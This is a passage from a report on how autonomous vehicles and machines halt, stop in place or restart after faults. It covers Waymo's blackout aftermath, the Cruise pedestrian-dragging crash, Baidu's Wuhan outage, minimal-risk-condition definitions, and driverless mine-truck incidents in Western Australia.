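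At the March hearing, Waymo told supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents and changed how its operations team responds to power cuts, but it could not say how many people it had added. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, and the company would not commit to that. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

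### What the regulators asked for

In May 2026, Utilities Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The company described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, found the answer responsive and on 14 August approved the company's expansion into more of California. Citing the December blackout, San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its streets and trolley tracks. The staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the vehicles' safe operation. The approval shows that Waymo's safety plan was complete, but is little evidence of how the company would handle another surge in requests for remote approval.

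The DMV issued new rules in April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds since 1 July. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

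Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and whether it involved several of their cars at once. A car stopped in an active travel lane counts only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so a car that blocks an intersection for 15 minutes, gets remote approval and continues does not count. Under this definition, more than 96% of the stops logged in the December blackout would have gone unreported. The Utilities Commission's stoppage figures include these stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of those figures as confidential and released the December total voluntarily. SFMTA wants the number, duration and location of stops made public so that cities can plan for emergencies.

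### Flat batteries in July and a recall in November

Three days after the 30-second rule took effect, Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again, when large crowds came to see the Fourth of July fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, reported that heavy traffic and unplanned road closures left some cars without power, and that tow trucks had to remove them. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported dozens of stalled cars, several with flat batteries. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reported that Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and move the vehicles.

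None of these accounts establishes that the remote assistants were overloaded, so the events in July are weak evidence about the queue. They do show that a waiting car can run out of power, because an electric car's computers and sensors keep using power while it stands still. In December, most of the stopped cars could move again once a remote assistant answered, but a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. Cars caught in the same jam may also run out of power at about the same time.

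Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for standards that test whether driverless cars perform reliably in extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. KQED quoted the letter in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In the same report, the head of the firefighters' union described lines of robotaxis in which the first car does not know what to do and the others stop behind it.

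In November the cars made the opposite mistake and kept driving when they should have stopped. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another that appeared to try to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there were no collisions.

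On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

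Waymo then issued a recall on 20 November, in the form of a software update. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person is directing traffic by hand. If cars proceed more readily without asking, remote assistants have less work but also fewer chances to catch errors such as misreading a closure. If the cars share the same software, one such error can send several of them into the same closure.

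The two problems could easily occur together in a blackout. Waymo reported that police had to direct traffic by hand at San Francisco intersections on 20 December. After the power-cut update, a car should cross a dark intersection more decisively. This is an improvement when the car is taking turns with other drivers, but it is dangerous if the car has misunderstood an officer's signal to stop.

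## When stopping or pulling over does harm: Cruise in 2023 and Baidu in 2026

Two years before the San Francisco blackout, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, severely injured a woman in the same city by moving when it should have stayed still. It was carrying out a fallback that took the car out of the traffic lane after a collision. In March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan and stayed there, some with passengers inside.

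### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from an external investigation. Cruise commissioned that investigation and parts of it are redacted, so Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

At 9:29 PM an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

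The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
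| Under 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a tyre on her legs |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived.

### A fallback acting on a wrong diagnosis

The software had lost track of the woman while the Nissan was hitting her. Just before the Cruise car hit her, it detected "occupied space" ahead, treated it as a possible person, as programmed, and braked hard. The tracking data were poor, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to the bumper. Relying on these data, the collision detector classified the frontal run-over as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of the lane after a side impact.

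The investigators found no failed hardware or software. In the taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues, the combination of faults *f* was therefore empty, which should make the car fail-operational, but the outcome was clearly fail-unsafe. The car pulled over as its designers intended, but it was responding to a situation that didn't exist because its model of the world was wrong.

A human driver who felt the bump would probably have stayed put and got out to look, even without knowing exactly where the woman was. The car's software made a cautious assumption about the unidentified object when it braked, but dropped that assumption a twentieth of a second after stopping, although nothing had shown where the object had gone. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. An error in the car's map also contributed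 to the car moving again.

A second fallback, triggered by wheel slip, ended the dragging. It didn't detect a person either, but it used a different signal, so the mistaken diagnosis didn't affect it. Without this fallback, the pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have made its cars quick to clear the lane because San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. This is a guess, as the investigation gives no motive beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. If it is right, Cruise reduced a known harm from stopping but created a rarer and much worse one.

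### Waiting for confirmation before moving

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. The *ODI Resume* (2025), which records the close of an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as describing the defect as one in which the car might, after some collisions, "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October, but this was the company's own assessment, and its engineers already knew the details of that crash. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025.

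Koopman's proposal is broader than the recall. Under it, before a car moves after a crash, its software should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. If the car has hit a pedestrian, it should stay still until a remote person confirms that it may move. The Cruise car sent a request for help after the crash but started to pull over without waiting for an answer.

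The timing supports Koopman. Remote staff had a connection within five seconds, so if the car had stayed still for about ten seconds, they could have looked at the scene before it moved. They later reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps.

It's less certain that the assistants would have given the right answer. The first clip they received was three seconds long and showed only the impact, and the company initially classified the crash as minor based on their description. An assistant in a hurry might have approved the pull-over. The proposal therefore depends on the car staying still by default until somebody specifically confirms that the area around and beneath it is clear. The car shouldn't move because a request timed out or because somebody gave a general "go ahead".

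Such a hold blocks a lane, which briefly delays other drivers on a city street with a 25 mph limit. On a freeway it could cause a second crash, which is the best argument for letting a car clear the lane after a minor side impact. The holds would add little work for remote staff. NHTSA's record lists 1,113 Cruise reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, of which five were collisions. Requests after collisions would also rarely arrive together, unlike the requests about dark signals that overwhelmed Waymo's assistants.

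The recall changed only Cruise's cars. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, by the former aviation-safety researcher Bauranov, describes a Waymo that hit a metal barrier while turning, eight months after the Cruise crash. The car tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov also reports that NHTSA's incident database includes cases of robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, but gives no counts, so we can't tell from the article how common this is. Drawing on aviation, Bauranov proposes that when one company's vehicles show a dangerous behaviour, the regulator should be able to make every company test for it.

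### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

At 8:57 PM, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police said they suspected a system failure, nobody was hurt, and the investigation was continuing.

Most of the other well-known details have weaker support. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads.

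The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary marking a hundred days since the outage, states, without giving a source, that broken communication with the cloud platform triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, states that Baidu's customer service similarly told one passenger that a network fault was to blame.

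A shared cause is very likely, because a hundred cars don't develop independent faults on the same evening. It could have been a lost link (drone operators' term for a broken connection to the remote operator), but a bad software update or corrupt data sent to the whole fleet could look the same to people on the street. The passenger who heard about the network fault also said the car had been jerky from the start of the trip, which fits either an intermittent connection or a problem in the driving software.

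On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. The only official explanation still appears to be the preliminary one from the police, a "system failure".

Passengers' accounts show how a halt can become less safe with time. One passenger read on the car's screen that they should stay inside with the seat belt on and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come. This passenger reached customer service through the emergency button, opened the door and walked away. Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

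Reuters reported that the doors could be opened but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Staying inside was also risky. The hundred-day commentary describes several rear-end collisions with stopped cars. The police did not mention these collisions, but both accounts could be accurate, since the police said only that nobody was injured.

### China's permit freeze and safety review

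Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. Later that month China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, says that three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out full reviews and strengthen monitoring. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new test projects or enter new cities. Existing services run by Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide continued.

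The freeze lasted about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) dates its end to July. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, permits resumed in some cities, and the driving-software company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts by early August, but FintecDaily found that users in one of them waited a long time without any car accepting their order.

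China's response covered every company, which is roughly what Bauranov wants from American regulators. But it did not include a public account of what went wrong, which is the other half of the aviation model. Officials may have explained the failure to the companies privately. If they did not, Baidu's competitors spent three months reviewing their systems without knowing which fault to look for.

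The most specific technical change is in a draft mandatory national standard, which its drafters completed on 16 June. According to the hundred-day commentary, it requires a driving system to carry out a reasonable strategy with on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff. That would rule out stopping in a traffic lane merely because a link had dropped, unless regulators accept such a stop as "reasonable".

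### The dispute over the minimal risk condition

Whether a stop like those in Wuhan counts as a success depends on the definition of a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3 a human driver must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the automated system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Under J3016, what counts as a minimal risk condition can vary with the type of failure, the conditions the system was designed for and the circumstances at the time. Koopman notes that safety is outside the document's stated scope.

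In the essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argues that such a flexible definition is circular, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach with its own limitations, every system that can stop will always reach it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as level 4, and level 3 would no longer exist.

Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the driving system can achieve given its own faults and those of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition allows for faults in the vehicle and the road but not in the driving system. Smith defines the expected condition as, at minimum, a stop outside any active travel lane, unless the vehicle or the driving environment prevents it.

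A broken driveshaft in heavy traffic prevents a car from reaching the roadside, and so does a blizzard that blocks the road. In both cases, stopping in the lane meets the expectation. If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do, but Smith would record the stop as a failure because a working driving system would have reached the roadside. Smith isn't proposing that the damaged car should head for the shoulder anyway.

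The Wuhan stops resemble the deer example if a lost link caused them, since the wheels, brakes and roads were presumably working. Smith treats a missing backup power supply as a shortcoming of the driving system, and dependence on a single link seems like a similar shortcoming. Baidu could reply that a mobile network is part of the driving environment, and Smith concedes that the line between the system and everything else is hard to draw. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith added that a car that pauses in an active lane for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

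The floor specifies where a trip should end, but the Cruise crash shows that it also needs a separate rule about when a car may start moving to get there. The robotaxi had already stopped, in an active lane, and moved because its software was directing it to the kind of place that Smith's definition favours. The exception for the driving environment would cover a woman under the car, but the car can apply that exception only if it detects her.

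In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) use publicly documented incidents to challenge the idea of the safe stop. They compiled a table of eleven entries from news reports, city filings and a legislative hearing, and classified each as a failure of perception, planning or control, or some combination. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five. The cases include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, cars that pulled over in bad weather in Austin and partly blocked a ramp, and a robotaxi that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026.

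Tandon and colleagues conclude that stopping alone does not guarantee safety and that cars need to understand people who direct traffic. A few good examples are enough to support the first conclusion, and the paper has them. The examples do not show how often stops do harm or how many crashes they prevent. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent reporting leaves the full picture unknown. Four entries also describe cars that moved when they should have stayed put, including one that drove away from police. The Cruise crash is another of the four, but the paper attributes the extra harm to a sudden stop. Koopman's timeline contradicts this, because the dragging began when the car set off again.

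Their proposed remedy would have helped somewhat in Wuhan. If each car's on-board computer could have followed an officer's spoken instruction to move to the roadside, police could have cleared the roads without Baidu's servers, though only one car at a time. The technology is immature. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures.

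### What current rules require of a stop

SAE's 2021 text still lacks Smith's floor. A revision seems to be coming or may already exist. The catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of J3016, marks it for revision. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a United Nations working group's list of topics mentions an "SAE J3016-2026".

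United Nations Regulation No. 185 of June 2026 requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The negotiating documents leave fairly open where a vehicle should stop. An explanatory text that experts discussed for the draft states that the regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how, or what the end state is. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot, any of which could qualify depending on the situation and what the system can do. Smith's objection applies here because a less capable system gets a lower target.

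Two other provisions discourage stopping in traffic. In an April proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE says that a vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The draft also prohibited unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance, also listed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to clarify that ordinary acts such as slowing for a traffic light do not breach this prohibition, but a hundred cars stopped in traffic lanes for an hour or more plausibly would. The draft does not define "safe location", however, as SAE pointed out in another comment. The final version amended the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so the wording that now binds manufacturers may differ from the text discussed in April.

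Rules about leaving a stop are even less detailed. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, reviewed European and international requirements for what happens after a private car has reached a minimal risk condition. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave it only once the system's self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A 2024 ISO standard always requires a person to be involved. Neither gives much detail on how to get the car back into traffic or off the road.

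These rules might not have kept the Cruise car stopped. Its first stop ended an emergency braking manoeuvre, and the software was still working towards a minimal risk condition when the car dragged the woman. A rule about leaving that condition would not have applied until after the pull-over. In Wuhan, the rules would have kept cars stopped too long. Kröger and Brettin list an interrupted radio connection among the reasons for a fallback stop, and note that a remote operator needs a stable radio connection to end one. A car that has stopped because its link failed then has to wait for the link to return or for somebody to reach it on foot.

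### What the cars needed to know

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was. If the link was all that failed, the Wuhan cars should have kept moving slowly to the nearest place outside the traffic.

| Evidence | Cruise | Wuhan, if only the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in moving | A recent impact with a possible person whose position was unknown | No known danger beyond ordinary traffic |
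| Danger in staying | Low on a 25 mph street | High on busy or elevated roads, and rising as passengers waited |
| Ability to see and steer | Good in general, poor close to and beneath the car | Presumably intact |
| Remote help | Connected within five seconds | Unavailable or unreliable |

Most of this information was available on board. Cruise's software had recorded an impact with something it presumed to be a person, and had not since detected that person walking or lying clear of the car. Engineers could have programmed the car to stay still in that case without giving it a better sensor. A Baidu car could have tested whether its cameras, lidar, steering and brakes worked without the network, and its map should have shown whether it was on an elevated road.

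A car should check whether it might have hit somebody before it checks whether it is blocking a lane, and it should move only if it clearly has not hit anyone. The reverse order would repeat the Cruise crash, while this order avoids it and still allows the car to clear the road in a case like Wuhan. The car should next check whether it can see and steer well enough to reach a safer place. If the Wuhan fault was in the driving software itself, the cars would have failed this check, and stopping in the lane may have been the best they could do. Baidu has not disclosed the cause, so this remains uncertain.

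A collision during a network failure would be the hardest case, because the car must not move without confirmation that nobody is underneath, and it could not get that confirmation remotely. It would have to stay in the lane with its hazard lights on until someone at the scene could look underneath and release it. Police officers and firefighters would need a control for this that they could use without calling the company. In San Francisco, the firefighters who came to free the woman had to ask Cruise's remote staff, over the car's voice link, to keep it from moving.

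## Driverless mine trucks and the danger of restarting

Mine workers who approach a halted machine need to know that it will stay halted, as the firefighters at the Cruise crash did. Driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock around open pits, can weigh about 400 tonnes. When one can't continue on its own, somebody may have to drive out and climb aboard. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US occupational-safety institute NIOSH, cites figures showing about 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia.

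A central control system gives each truck exclusive use of a stretch of road. Vehicles with people aboard, such as water carts and light vehicles, report their positions over the mine's wireless network so the trucks can avoid them.

### Incident Report 286

On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mine-safety regulator at the time, describes what happened next.

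Vehicles near the two trucks had lost contact with the control system, and a protective zone around those vehicles was holding the trucks in place. Such a zone makes sense because a vehicle that has stopped reporting its position may have moved. Staff mistakenly thought that the trucks themselves had lost contact.

Two operators went out to drive the trucks away manually. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the vehicles in the area, believing that none of the trucks could resume driving by themselves. When they deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact, its protective zone disappeared, and nothing else was stopping the trucks. The trucks resumed their last command and sounded two horn blasts to signal that they were about to move forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

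Apart from the trailer, the equipment worked as designed. Whoever ended the halt probably didn't know it, because as they saw it they were switching a vehicle off. DMIRS listed staff's ability to override critical safety controls as one of the contributory causes, and suggested that earlier network faults might have made the operators less alert to the danger.

### Exception mode and suspended mode

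The trucks were in "exception" mode. A truck in this mode has applied all its brakes because the control system detected some condition, and it can resume autonomous driving as soon as that condition clears. DMIRS classes exception mode as unsafe to approach and distinguishes it from suspension. The incident report doesn't describe how a truck leaves suspension, but the distinction only makes sense if a suspended truck doesn't restart just because the original fault has cleared.

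From the ground, both look like a parked truck. Lights on the truck show its mode, but the operators didn't notice them. Their mistaken diagnosis may have contributed, because a truck that has lost its link seems unlikely to receive an instruction to move.

The horn gave the operators some warning. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) recommends that drivers sound two beeps and wait five seconds before moving forward. A driver can look around during those seconds and decide not to go. The driverless trucks did not detect that people were about to board, so the warning worked only because the operators heard it and reacted in time, which would have been harder for someone halfway up the ladder.

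DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having the trucks follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to board them.

### Who or what may end a halt

A self-clearing halt lasts only while its trigger is present. A latched halt continues until the trigger is gone and an authorised person releases it. Exception mode is self-clearing, whereas a spacecraft's safe mode is latched.

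Self-clearing halts save much time at a remote site. In a hypothetical example, the network drops out for two minutes and ten trucks stop. If they restart automatically, the mine loses 20 minutes of truck time. If one crew has to visit each truck and spends ten minutes on each, the last truck waits 100 minutes and the mine loses 550 minutes of truck time, or more than nine hours.

A controller could release the trucks remotely, which is much faster, but controllers are scarce and overworked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a researcher who saw some controllers work up to six hours without a break. A busy controller with ten releases to approve may not check each truck's surroundings, and may not have a good view of them anyway.

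When a latched halt has to be cleared in person, it also puts people on the haul roads. In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at an open pit in Western Australia, and other driverless trucks began passing it in a single lane. A worker boarded the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this to the driver.

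The main danger of a self-clearing halt is that the system may check only the trigger before restarting. The trucks in Report 286 resumed a command issued before two people on foot arrived. Cruise's robotaxi likewise moved after its first stop without determining where the woman was. Pipeline operators can also make a spill worse by restarting a line during a leak.

A sensible compromise is to let halts clear automatically while nobody is nearby, but latch them before anyone sets out. Maintenance crews already work this way. The 2026 code describes how they lock a machine's energy source, attach a tag, and try to start the machine to confirm that the lock works. If sending out the two operators had automatically suspended both trucks, deactivating the last vehicle would not have released them.

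This wouldn't work for a truck that has lost its link, because it can't receive an instruction to suspend itself. It would need to latch on its own before a crew could reach it, or have a switch that people can reach without stepping into its path. The approach also works only if the control room knows that somebody is coming. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) studied incidents at one Western Australian mine in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* and found that vehicles had overtaken stationary driverless trucks before anyone had taken control of the trucks.

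### The Christmas Creek collision

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron-ore mine reversed slowly into a parked truck. Its back corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to a newspaper report repeated in AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. The Mining.com article *Not so autonomous* links the collision to a loss of wi-fi coverage.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a more detailed press account, in which the truck stopped when it lost contact. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then reversed anyway.

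Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", as Burton (2019) reported in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*. The company also said nobody had been at risk. Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mines safety, said his department had begun investigating and would review the company's report before deciding on further action.

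Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree with Gaines and consider it clear that some kind of communications error was involved. Both positions could be right if Gaines was not counting the wireless network as part of the autonomous system, but that would be a narrow definition of the system, since the trucks stop when they lose the network.

The press accounts don't make clear whether the truck resumed by itself or somebody released it. A latched halt could have prevented the collision if the truck resumed by itself, but not if a controller overrode the lidar's detection. Pascoe and colleagues found something similar at the mine they studied, where trucks detected earth banks behind them and then reversed over the banks after somebody overrode the detection.

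### The Jimblebar collision and braking on wet roads

A halt also works only if the brakes can stop the truck in its lane. On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine. According to the regulator's summary, an empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, according to Mining Technology, and no workers were present. BHP blamed the slippery road. Chaplyn said the company had not limited the trucks' speed when the unexpected rain came, and his department issued an improvement notice.

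The 2026 code gives a formula for stopping distance. Leaving out reaction time and the delay before the brakes engage, the distance in metres is

*V*² ÷ [254 × (*d* + 0.01*g*)]

Here *V* is the speed in km/h, *d* is a friction factor, and *g* is the road's gradient in percent, negative for downhill. The code uses *d* = 0.47 for a good, dry road.

In July 2017, an empty driverless truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a seven-degree ramp (a gradient of about 12%). The formula gives a braking distance of 25 metres on a dry surface and 78 metres if water halves the friction. If *d* falls to about 0.12, the brakes only balance gravity and the truck can't stop on the slope.

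The actual truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h within its lane. It then crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered its hardest braking, and slid into the bank beside the road. An initial investigation found that somebody had overwatered the ramp, and engineers concluded from the data that the truck had operated as designed.

Loss of communication can cause the same kind of slide. Pascoe and colleagues report that trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network and often left their lanes as a result. In the early days, even slowing down caused trouble, because trucks braked at once from 60 km/h when they reached a 20 km/h zone. Each truck has exclusive use of the road immediately ahead, so a gentler stop within that stretch would often be safer, provided no vehicle with people aboard had strayed into it.

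It would be better still for a truck to slow down whenever the road is wet, before anything goes wrong. Human drivers notice rain, slow down and warn one another over the radio. The driverless trucks in the study could not detect a wet road and relied on people to lower speed limits and adjust the traction controls.

### What the Western Australian code requires

The state's code of practice for these machines is still the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The broader road and traffic code of August 2026 has a short section on autonomous equipment and refers readers to the 2015 code for details.

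The 2015 code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations, and most of its advice on communication failures uses "should". An autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when it loses communications, and if part of the system fails, the system should shut down to a safe condition. The code defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". By that definition, the trucks in Report 286 were no longer in a safe state once the operators approached.

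The code recommends that mines have procedures for retrieving vehicles from autonomous areas and for checking, clearing and acknowledging changes of mode. It lists restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate awareness of its surroundings as a risk, and classes a start without an "all clear" as a reportable incident. But it doesn't specify whether a halted vehicle must stay stopped until someone releases it, or who may do so. The firmest requirement relevant to Report 286 is that workers must be competent in their tasks and be instructed in how the system functions.

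The 2026 code also recommends that companies planning to introduce autonomous equipment assess the risks of recovering vehicles and of overwatered roads that lead to emergency braking and loss of control.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise the 2015 code for omitting an understanding of human behaviour from the expertise it recommends for a risk assessment. They also think it relies too much on functional safety, which concerns the reliability of safety-related components. Report 286 supports them, because reliable trucks did what they were supposed to do while people misunderstood their mode. A more reliable network would have prevented that sequence of events, but not the confusion between the two kinds of stop.

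### Incident rates before and after automation

The best-known evidence that driverless haulage is safer comes from Pascoe and colleagues' study of a mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. The researchers classified 998 recorded incidents involving haul trucks from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine changed from human drivers to full automation. The mine's overall incident rate fell by 91%, from 589 per million truck hours in the first year to 51 in the last.

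This is a before-and-after comparison at a single mine, so other changes there could account for some of the fall. The direct comparison shows a much smaller difference of about 11%, with 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for manual ones. The full article in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* (2022) also gives an average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible if both calculations use the same incidents and hours, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or the calculations use different data.

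Recording practices may also have mattered. The researchers found that staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety.

The injury figures are more persuasive. In the study, drivers in the manual operation had 136 injuries, and technicians in the driverless one had three. That is about 230 injuries per million hours compared with six, based on the hours implied by the study's rates. Many of the drivers' injuries were to backs, necks and shoulders, which can't happen when nobody is in the cab. The driverless operation had different problems, such as lane breaches, which made up 190 of its 432 incidents.

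Company figures also favour automation. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at manual ones, though Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the manual sites in other ways. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, concludes that collision risk is much lower with automation, but its example is the same fall of more than 90% at Jimblebar.

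Driverless haulage therefore probably reduces incidents overall, although by how much is uncertain. These rates are per hour of truck operation and do not measure the danger of boarding a stopped truck. Measuring that danger would require a count of how often people board stopped trucks, which none of these comparisons includes.

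## Automatic shutdown on unattended platforms and pipelines

Restarting an unattended offshore gas platform after a shutdown may require sending people to it, as with a stopped mine truck. But the platform has a better safe state than most machines, because closing the valves at its edges keeps the gas in the pipelines. Much of the cost of a shutdown is then lost production.

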